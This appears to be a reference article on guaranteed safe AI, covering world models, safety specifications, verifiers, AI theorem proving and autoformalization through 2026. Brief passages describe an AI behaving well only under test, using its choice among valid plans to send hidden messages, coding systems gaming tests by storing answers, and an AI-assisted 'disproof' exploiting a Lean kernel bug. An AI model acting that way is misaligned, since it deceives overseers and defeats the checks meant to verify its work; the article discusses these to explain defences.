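# Progress toward guaranteed safe AI: technical milestones through 2025 and since

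## What guaranteed safe AI requires and how progress can be graded

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee, which outsiders can check, that its effects will stay within stated limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers including David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, introduced the name in May 2024. Several of them had been pursuing separate research programmes. Co-author Ben Goldhaber recalls in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, that they noticed how far these programmes had converged when they met at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

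Developers usually judge whether an AI system is safe by building it, testing it on many examples and training away the bad behavior they find. The proposal is a response to this practice, and Nora Ammann, another co-author, explains in the same interview why testing alone falls short. Testers can try only a small part of what a system will meet in use. A system might behave well because it is being tested. And a powerful system, once released, may change the world enough to create conditions that no tester foresaw. Ammann compares AI with bridges, about a quarter of which, by Ammann's account, collapsed within ten years in the 1870s. Today a civil engineer can calculate the very small chance that a particular bridge will fail under a particular load. Goldhaber's example for AI is a system that draws up plans for power infrastructure, with a verified estimate that a plan has a one-in-a-million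 chance of leaving its permitted tolerances.

Nobody had such a system in 2024. That December, the survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) described the approach as promising but "still only a theoretical framework". Six months later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, listed it as a direction worth pursuing and judged that existing methods could not yet give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

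### The three components

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced jointly by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier (Definition 3.1).

A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. It is separate from any internal model of the world the AI may have learned, and verifying the system does not require extracting that internal model. The world model need not be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the use and the kind of harm.

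A **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects or behaviors are acceptable. It might forbid a system from communicating outside certain channels, copying itself to other computers, or letting a reactor exceed some pressure. Most useful specifications concern outcomes, so the framework needs a world model. A rule about outputs alone can ban a certain command to a valve, but linking that command to the reactor's pressure requires a model of the plant.

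A **verifier** is a procedure that establishes, with a proof or a sound bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. A sound bound is a limit that the true value provably cannot cross. The verifier should also produce something others can audit, so that a regulator or a rival company does not have to rely on the developer's claims.

The definition allows a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, and likewise for specifications. With a set of models 𝓜, one can write a typical guarantee as

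P(the system violates the specification within T steps, according to M) ≤ ε, for every M in 𝓜.

Here ε is the tolerated risk and T is the period the guarantee covers. An outright proof of safety is the special case in which no violation can occur.

### What the guarantee is about

In a simple invented example, an AI system controls a heater, and the specification requires that the temperature never exceed 50 degrees. The world model states that the temperature in the next minute equals the present temperature T, plus the change u that the AI chooses, plus a disturbance w between −1 and 1 degree. Engineers add a gate that blocks any u larger than 49 − T. The next temperature is then at most T + (49 − T) + 1 = 50, so the specification holds whatever change the AI proposes and however opaque its internals are.

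The room can still overheat even though the proof is correct. If someone opens a furnace door and the disturbance reaches 3 degrees, the temperature can climb to 52. If the thermometer reads low, the gate uses the wrong value of T. Neither event refutes the proof, because the world model excluded both. Every guarantee in the framework depends on its world model's assumptions in this way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same point about formal verification, which it calls a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

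Proponents accept an inexact model if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system can do and possibly more. A guarantee proved for such a model also holds for the real system. The heater model, for example, only confines the disturbance to a range, so the range must be wide enough to include every disturbance that can occur. But the wider the range, the more harmless actions the gate must block. Whether anyone can build such models for complicated parts of the world is the most disputed question about the framework.

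Using probabilities weakens the assumption but does not remove it. Suppose the chance that the disturbance exceeds 1 degree is at most one in a million in any given minute. Adding the risks for each minute bounds the risk of overheating during a day at 1,440 in a million, or about 0.14%. Over a year, the same sum gives a bound of roughly 53%, which is close to useless. Because long guarantees are hard to get, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or falls back to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Risk still accumulates across periods, but each renewal lets operators compare the model with fresh data. The paper also proposes monitoring the system during use and switching to a simpler, more trusted controller when observations stop matching the model.

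A specification can be too weak, meaning that unwanted or trivial programs also satisfy it. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The fix is to also require that the output contain exactly the items of the input. Any programmer would notice this gap, but a missing clause in a specification for "the grid operates safely" may be much harder to notice. A verifier won't detect the omission, because it checks only what the specification states.

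A related worry is that when many plans satisfy a specification, an AI with harmful goals could use its choice among them to send a hidden message or cause a hidden effect. Defenders of the framework have suggested also requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or withhold it, which limits its influence to one bit. Few engineering problems have a unique solution, so in practice the likelier remedy is to limit the AI's freedom of choice without eliminating it.

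### Three ladders

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks the ways of building each component on a ladder. World models run from 0 to 5:

- At level 0 there is no explicit world model, and assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the design.
- Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read.
- Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models (models that state what causes what, and with what probability), which people can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already proposed.
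- Level 3 is one or more such causal models that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4 is a model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5 dispenses with a particular model, because the guarantee covers all possible worlds.

The ladder for specifications runs from 0, where there is none, to 7, and specifications at higher levels are more explicit and cover more of what matters. The ladder for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and the next levels are various kinds of testing. Methods around levels 6 and 7 provably approach the right answer if they run for long enough, but a user who stops them early cannot be sure how far off they are. Levels 8 and 9 give sound bounds on the probability of a violation, and level 10 is outright proof.

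A system at level 0 on any of the ladders falls outside Definition 3.1 because it lacks a required part. Above level 0, the boundary is a matter of degree. The paper calls for a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10, but where nothing better is possible it also accepts a proof that the system will converge toward satisfying the specification as data or computing power grows. Ordinary testing, however extensive, provides neither kind of proof.

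The ladders are independent, so a high position on one can mislead. Even a flawless proof about a level 1 simulator applies only to the simulator, and if the simulator is wrong about icy roads, the guarantee is too. A guarantee is only as strong as its weakest component, which in 2024 was the world model for most uses outside software.

### How machines check proofs

The upper levels of the verifier ladder depend on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program or design has a stated property. Most formal verification uses two families of tools.

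A **proof assistant**, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a proof. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. The assistant breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program, the **kernel**, accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of the logic. Errors elsewhere in the assistant, including in the automation that fills in routine steps, cannot make it accept an invalid proof, because the kernel checks that output too.

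The kernel checks a proof in the same way whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or a million random attempts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this point to explain why a small proof checker is enough: people can leave the search for a proof to a powerful system they do not trust, provided that they trust the checker. Humans still have to examine the axioms, which are the statements that the proof takes for granted. They also have to check that the formal statement means what its informal source meant, a property known as faithfulness, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

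The other family consists of **solver-based tools** for programmers. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus offers something similar for Rust programs. The programmer annotates the code with conditions. For example, a method that withdraws money might require that the amount does not exceed the balance, and ensure that the new balance equals the old one minus the amount. The tool translates the code and conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, which tries to prove that the conditions always hold. Often this works without any handwritten proof. When it does not, the programmer supplies hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. In exchange for this convenience, the user has to trust the solver and the translation into formulas, which together are far larger than a proof assistant's kernel.

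Such a tool can prove something useful about an AI system without analysing the AI's internals. *Containment Verification* (2026) represents the AI in Dafny as a method with an empty body. Only the type of its output, an "action", is specified, so the proof must cover every possible action. This makes the empty method a sound overapproximation of the AI. The proof is about the layer of ordinary software that turns these actions into real events, which plays the same role as the heater's gate. If that layer keeps to its specification for every action the AI could return, it does so even when the AI is hostile. The paper acknowledges that nothing is proved about the AI itself. An action that the specification permits, such as sending a persuasive message to an employee, can still do damage.

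### Software and the rest of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* illustrates the framework with eight example problems, ranging from translating code to stabilizing the climate. Some require modeling far more of the world than others.

Two of the eight are about software, where the world model is little more than assumptions about the inputs a program may receive and what an attacker may do. For example, verifying a translation from one programming language to another requires a formal account of both languages and a proof that the new program behaves like the old one on every permitted input. The computer's hardware has to work as intended, but the world model does not have to describe weather, traffic or cells.

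Most of the other examples require a model of physical, biological or human processes, and so do the uses that funders have in mind. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the plan of a British government research programme, names electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks as possible early demonstrations. A proposal for biology shows how much harder such cases are than software. Some of the framework's defenders argue that one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by examining every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, and showing that none of these pairings lets the virus in. This overapproximation avoids simulating a human body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Even this simplified approach needs a reliable model of how each pair of proteins interacts, and its advocates concede that it is beyond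 current capabilities.

Progress on verified software is therefore weak evidence of progress on world models. An AI that writes a flawless verified program is working in a domain where people built the objects and wrote down the rules, so its success does not show that it can produce a trustworthy description of a power grid in a storm. Better theorem proving would make the final proof easier once such a description existed, but it would not correct errors in the description. Defenders of the approach expect it to suit domains that are not chaotic and that science already understands well. They do not recommend it for chatbots, since they doubt that anyone can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation.

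### Six capabilities and four grades of evidence

The position paper names avenues of research but sets no dated targets, so one cannot grade progress by checking which milestones the field has reached. The avenues do imply a list of tasks that people or machines must be able to do.

*Proof search* is needed because the verifier's high-assurance guarantees require proofs, and proofs about real systems have been slow and expensive to write by hand. *Autoformalization*, the automatic translation of informal language into a formal one, is necessary because laws, safety standards and scientific papers are written in ordinary prose. *Verified code* matters both as a product and as part of the safety system, since gates, monitors and controllers are programs. *World models* are a separate capability for the reasons given above. *Quantitative guarantees* are mathematical bounds on what a controller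 or a neural network can do, used when a yes-or-no proof is not feasible. The sixth capability is *joining all of these in one system*, so that a particular AI meets a particular specification relative to a particular world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has an overlapping list that includes verifiable program synthesis, world models with formal guarantees, and building large systems from smaller verified parts.

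Announcements in this field are hard to compare because a test score, a proved theorem and a working railway can all count as "verified". The ladders don't solve this, because they rank guarantees by strength regardless of the setting in which they were obtained. The four grades in the following table are this reference's own, not the position paper's.

| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
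| 1. Benchmark result | A score on a fixed set of test problems | On miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems in formal language, the best success rate of AI provers rose from 26% to 63% in about a year, by late 2024 |
| 2. Standalone artifact | A checked proof or verified program of independent interest, made outside a benchmark | The machine-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, which Thomas Hales and collaborators completed in 2014 |
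| 3. Demonstrator | A working system tried on a realistic task with its intended users or data | An unmanned helicopter with formally verified software, which resisted professional hackers in a program of DARPA, the US defense research agency |
| 4. Deployed system | A system in regular use whose guarantee people rely on | The driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998 with safety-critical control software that its engineers had proved correct against a formal specification |

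People produced the proofs in the last three examples, using conventional tools and a great deal of labor. Formal guarantees thus reached the highest grade long before modern AI, in narrow settings, such as a closed train track, where engineers could control most of the surroundings.

The grades measure how close a result is to use, not how impressive it is. A proof that settles a famous conjecture is grade 2, while a modest controller in daily service would be grade 4, the top grade. Grade 4 also requires that operators or passengers depend on the guarantee. It is not enough that a product is popular or that its maker used a proof assistant during development.

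## Proofs of mathematical theorems found by AI

In proof search, a person supplies the formal statement of a theorem and a machine searches for a proof that the kernel accepts. Progress has been faster than almost every forecast. In mid-2024, the best AI systems could prove some problems from a competition for secondary-school students. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

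### Training against a proof checker

A proof in Lean can be written as a series of *tactics*, short commands that each replace the current goal with something simpler. After each tactic, Lean returns either the new goal or an error. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the prover starts with the goal of showing that a + b is even, given that a and b are even. One tactic writes a as 2k and b as 2m. Another supplies k + m as half of the sum. That leaves 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which a routine algebra tactic proves.

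Longer proofs are hard because the choices multiply. If 30 tactics look plausible at every step, a 20-step proof is one of about 3 × 10²⁹ sequences, so a prover needs good judgment about what to try. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, acquires that judgment by reinforcement learning, meaning that it practices and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, published the method in *Nature* that November. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the loop, which has four steps:

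1. A language model translates mathematical problems from prose into Lean. This produced about 80 million formal statements to practice on.
2. A second network, the solver, looks at the current goal and the facts already proved, and proposes a tactic.
3. Lean runs the tactic and returns the result.
4. A finished proof that Lean accepts earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. Training makes the moves in successful proofs more likely, and the solver tries again.

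A mistranslated problem does little harm in this loop because it is still well defined, and the kernel checks proofs against the formal statement as written.

The all-or-nothing reward doesn't help when a problem is far beyond the solver's ability, because every attempt earns 0 and the solver has nothing to learn from. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof addresses this by generating many variants of the hard problem and training on those alone for a while. The solver can solve some of the variants, and practice on them can make it able to solve the original.

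Two Chinese systems from 2025 split a proof into smaller parts instead. In DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a general language model plans the proof in prose, then writes a Lean skeleton that leaves the hard parts as gaps, each a subgoal with its own formal statement. A smaller prover fills the gaps, and the assembled proof, paired with the prose plan, becomes training data for a model that can both plan and prove. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) presents this as a way of uniting informal and formal reasoning. ByteDance's Seed-Prover states and proves intermediate results one at a time, keeps those that Lean accepts, and revises the rest using the error messages.

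Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. If the 20-step proof above divides into four independent parts of five steps each, the prover has to search about 100 million sequences instead of 3 × 10²⁹. The hard part is then finding a good split, which takes something closer to mathematical insight.

### Why a kernel is harder to cheat than a test suite

Developers also train AI systems to write programs, usually by rewarding them for passing tests. A program can pass a fixed set of tests by storing the expected answers, so a system can learn to get full reward for useless code. Proofs don't allow this shortcut, because a theorem about every whole number needs an argument that covers every whole number, and the kernel rejects a wrong argument however persuasive it sounds.

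A prover could still cheat by leaving a gap marked as unfinished, adding a convenient axiom or proving a slightly different statement, but simple programs can detect all of these. Bugs in the kernel are harder to deal with. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes how an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, exploited such a bug to get past Lean's kernel in July 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen any AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless asked to. That is one developer's experience, and the incentive to exploit bugs will grow as people ask for harder proofs.

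### From competition problems to open conjectures

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024 that AlphaProof and a companion geometry system had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal performance. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the competition. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

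DeepSeek reported in April 2025 that its prover solved 88.9% of miniF2F, up from 63.5% for the company's previous prover in August 2024. On PutnamBench, a harder set from a competition for North American undergraduates, the new prover solved only 49 of 658 problems. In July ByteDance reported that Seed-Prover had solved nearly all of miniF2F and more than half of PutnamBench. Seed-Prover also proved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, one of them after the competition had closed.

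All of these are benchmark results, which are grade 1 on the scale used here. Standalone artifacts were still rare at the end of 2025. The timeline kept by Lean's developers lists one for October, a Lean proof that resolved a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős and was written largely by prompting an AI. Hubert and colleagues noted that AlphaProof had limitations on difficult problems of other kinds.

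In September 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude to turn the known 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a machine-checked proof of 13 million lines (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). This was a major feat of formalization, but Andrew Wiles had supplied the mathematics in the 1990s.

In October, OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics at once. Fewer than half came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error.

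One paper with a Lean proof settles the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. The conjecture concerns long lists of constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Assuming P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, it states that no efficient method can reliably distinguish lists in which almost all constraints can hold together from lists in which almost none can. It follows that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the best standard approximation is intractable. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the conjecture for years, found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some alien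 craziness". Before proof assistants, mathematicians might have taken years to check a paper this hard to read.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from its smooth trend. Some zeros are easy to find: −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces. In ordinary notation it reads:

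for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2.

The condition s ≠ 1 is a technicality. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to return something.

Few people expected a proof soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt by Claude that August, which fell short of a proof but improved a lower bound on the fraction of zeros that behave as Riemann predicted.

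On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge chose the approach, which adapts an argument known to work in a simpler setting, and Claude then did much of the technical work, so the discovery was not purely the result of proof search.

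Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a prose version would run to about 60,000 pages.

The proof's 17 million lines of code were checked within a day, though nobody could read them that quickly. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared on November 21 and certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had compared the theorem proved in the code with a separate file that contained only Mathlib's statement, which rules out a quietly redefined term. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers had accepted an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the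 source files could not interfere.

The checking was quick. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, timed one checker, con-leche, at 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. Rubinstein ran a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo and confirmed that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

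According to Lean's creator (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*), Claude wrote con-leche, together with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, under close human supervision. An AI-written checker thus helped to certify an AI-found proof, but the certification did not rely only on AI-written software. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own correctness proof, and other people had written several of the remaining checkers in different programming languages. For the Riemann proof to be wrong, all of the checkers would need to have bugs that let through the same error.

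Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician announced a rival proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI in a 900-page draft. According to Williams, experts were still working through it days later. The draft was far shorter than Alpöge's proof and intended for human readers, but it had no formal version for a kernel to check.

On November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the 17-million-line AI proof that proves exactly the same statements in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reported the next day that all six kernels in Lean's standard distribution had accepted it after a five-hour run. People have been slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not fully prove any of them.

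### From theorems to safety guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* bases part of its argument on the prospect of an expert-level automated reasoner trained in a loop with a theorem prover. Such a reasoner now exists for pure mathematics, and on some problems it has surpassed experts' previous results. It is less clear how much the loop contributed. AlphaProof and the two Chinese provers clearly learned from Lean's feedback, but more than half of OpenAI's October papers came without Lean code, so its model can evidently find proofs in ordinary prose. For the strongest systems, the theorem prover may matter more for trusting the results than for producing them.

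The framework needs that kind of trust, and mathematicians now handle proofs from untrusted systems much as its proponents hoped. When Anthropic asked the mathematician who runs Xena to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first isolated the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code might do anything, including delete files. He then borrowed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, because an ordinary computer could not compile the proof. A regulator auditing a proof of that size would need similar equipment. De Moura warns that the current method of rechecking proofs with independent kernels will not scale to the billion-line libraries that people are already proposing.

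Few people understand these proofs, which is a loss to mathematics but matters less for safety. Langley (2026) observes in *We have proof automation now* that once a statement is correct, the contents of its proof are in theory irrelevant, as long as a proof exists. This helps software verification, where writing proofs used to take most of the effort. The engineers who verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation.

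Mathematical theorems have generally been easy to state precisely. The Riemann hypothesis fits on two lines, and experts agreed on what those lines mean long before anyone had a proof. Other theorems need much longer statements. According to Xena, one AI-generated library's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that apparently no human has carefully checked. A specification for a large program may be similarly hard to check, but the program is already a formal object, so a proof can be about the program itself.

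A claim about a physical system also depends on its world model, as OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations shows. These equations are the standard description of flowing water and air, and OpenAI proved that their solutions can blow up, meaning that a smooth flow can reach infinite values in a finite time. (*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not match the prose proof it accompanies, but that dispute is about translation rather than the world model.) Real water never moves infinitely fast, so Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported the result as a flaw in the equations. Engineers will go on using them because measurements show that they describe ordinary flows very well, but experiments are needed to find where they stop doing so.

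## Translating informal statements and intentions into formal ones

The Riemann hypothesis was a convenient theorem to check because experts had agreed on its formal statement before anyone had a proof. Safety requirements, by contrast, usually exist only in prose or in someone's head. In 2024, autoformalization (automatic translation into a formal language) was good enough to supply AlphaProof with practice problems, but people still translated the Olympiad problems by hand. By the end of 2026, AI agents were translating thousands of research papers, far faster than anyone could check that the translations kept the original meaning.

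Autoformalization covers three tasks, the simplest of which is translating the statement of a theorem. The translation is often a few lines of Lean with the proof left blank, and it is judged only on whether it has the same meaning as the original prose.

Translating a whole proof takes more work, because proofs written for people skip steps that a proof assistant needs. The output is a formal statement and a complete proof. The kernel can check only that the proof establishes the statement, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) uses separate AI judges to compare the statement and the proof with the original prose.

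The third task is to turn what a user wants from a program into a specification. A textbook theorem is supposed to include all of its conditions, but a request for software rarely does. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a program to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user may want 1, 2, 3, 4 or, if every repeated number should go, 1, 3, 4, and even a skilled translator can't tell which from the request alone.

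### Training a translator and a prover together

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sketches a way to train AI on mathematical translation with few human-checked examples:

1. Language models extract definitions and statements from the literature of mathematics and computer science, and translate them into a formal language.
2. The first translator learns from a small stock of human-checked translations and from *cycle consistency*. This means that translating a sentence into formal language and back should recover roughly the original sentence. If a condition disappears on the way, the round trip can reveal the loss.
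3. A prover, trained at first on existing formal theorems, tries to prove the translated statements. It can use the informal proofs as sketches.
4. If the prover succeeds, and the statement helps to prove other results as its informal counterpart does, the translation counts as correct and becomes training data for the translator. The successful proof becomes training data for the prover.

Provability is a useful filter because many mistranslations turn a true theorem into a false one. Xena shows how easily this happens with Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, but no prover can prove it, so the loop would discard it.

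The filter is worse at catching mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove. If a translation's conditions can never all hold at once, the theorem is trivially true and a prover will quickly succeed. The usefulness test should catch that case, but a slightly weakened theorem could pass both tests.

Developers have built most of the parts of a loop that trains a translator and a prover together. *SemantEq* (2026) reviews earlier work on specialized translators, general models that use retrieval and feedback from a prover, and AI judges that select faithful translations for training. However, several of the largest translation projects of 2026 used general-purpose models that call Lean as a tool, without this joint training, so the loop may turn out to be one of several approaches.

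### Measuring faithfulness

The easiest way to test a translation is to compile it. A translation that compiles is well-formed Lean, with known symbols and matching types, but it can still state the wrong theorem.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks and found subtle errors. One true statement was that a nonempty set of real square matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looked like a word-for-word translation, but it was false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity. Three human reviewers graded this translation out of 10, and one gave it 10 while another gave it 2.

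A stricter test is whether a translation is provably equivalent to a trusted reference translation. A program searches for Lean proofs that each statement implies the other. Any two true theorems imply each other, because a proof of the second can ignore the first, so BEq, the method that Zhang and colleagues used, also checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from. The results are reliable when the search succeeds, but a failed search is inconclusive. Among 183 pairs of translations that other tests had accepted, BEq certified 113 as equivalent and left the rest undecided. The test also requires someone to supply a correct reference translation.

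That leaves expert judgment, which is slow and not always consistent. On a sample of 59 translations, pairs of reviewers agreed 76% to 91% of the time. Reviewers also missed errors. In one case, most of them approved a translation that had dropped the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

Because experts are scarce, researchers often use AI judges instead. Zhang and colleagues accept a translation if it compiles and two models from different companies both grade it at least 9 out of 10. This rule matched the majority of human reviewers in 54 of the 59 cases. It erred mostly by rejecting translations that the reviewers accepted. Humans confirmed about 96% of its acceptances and about 80% of its rejections.

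This rule makes it possible to measure how much the number of compiled translations overstates the number of correct ones. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, produced 54 translations that compiled when it had a single attempt and no tools, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When the model could read Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback made the model much better at the task, but an agent that keeps editing until the errors stop will sometimes change what the theorem means, and the number of translations that compiled but failed the test of meaning rose from 9 to 76.

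### Results on theorem statements

The best system of the GPT-5.2 generation in this comparison was an agent that used compiler feedback, a search of Lean's library and first drafts from a specialized model. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the 227 statements, and the judges accepted 57.7%. Models trained specifically to translate statements had 10% to 14% accepted in one attempt. Models trained to write proofs had only about 5% or 6% accepted, so being good at proving theorems evidently does not make a model good at stating them.

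Two 2026 models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did far better, even without tools. GPT-5.2, the sole judge, accepted each model's translations for 83% of the statements, compared with 21% for its own one-shot translations. The real success rate may well be higher, because two newer models reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors and the rest to mistakes by the judge or flawed textbook statements. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was one of those reviewers, so it graded some of its own work. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

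A short calculation explains why an old judge becomes a poor guide to a new translator. Suppose that a share e of a system's compiling translations are wrong, and that the judge rejects a share f of the good ones and accepts a share m of the bad ones. The share of rejections that reflect real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

If a judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones, real errors account for 79% of its rejections when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are wrong. Judges therefore have to become more accurate as translators improve, and at some point the remaining disagreements are about what the prose meant.

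More advanced material is easier to mistranslate. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning of the original. Its opening example is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A literal translation is false, because the empty set is compact and has no point where a function could attain a maximum. Mathematicians assume the set is nonempty without saying so, and a translator has to add that condition.

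All of these are benchmark results, grade 1 on this reference's scale.

### Whole papers and books

Formalization projects done mainly by AI have grown from tens of thousands of lines to millions in about a year. *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (Math, Inc., 2025) announced one of the first, a proof of a strong form of the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out. Gauss then worked on Maryna Viazovska's proofs of the densest ways to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gauss did the final stages of a formalization that people had begun in March 2024. For 24 dimensions, Math, Inc. (2026) gave Gauss only the original paper.

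General-purpose models soon did comparable work. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) set 30,000 Claude agents to work formalizing a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages. They report that the computing cost no more than they estimate a team of human experts would have. Anthropic describes early failures on Fermat's Last Theorem, in which agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of the theorem statements and their dependencies. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) recounts formalizing several research papers on the mathematics of fluids and diffusion with $200 AI subscriptions.

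| Project | Size in lines of Lean | Time | Human share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Prime Number Theorem, September 2025 | about 25,000 | 3 weeks | Gauss could work alone for hours at a time | Math, Inc. |
| Sphere packing in 8 dimensions, February 2026 | about 70,000, including human work | 5 days for the final stage | A detailed plan and nearly two years of formalization | EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* and Math, Inc. |
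| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions, early 2026 | about 130,000 more | 2 weeks | The original paper | Math, Inc. |
| Graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, March 2026 | 130,000 | 1 week | The textbook and the design of the multi-agent system | Gloeckle and colleagues |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | 13 million | 11 days | Occasional high-level instructions | Anthropic |
| Research papers on fluids and diffusion, autumn 2026 | 87,000 to 414,000 each | mostly 1 to 2 days each | Choice of sources, instructions and supervision | Armstrong |

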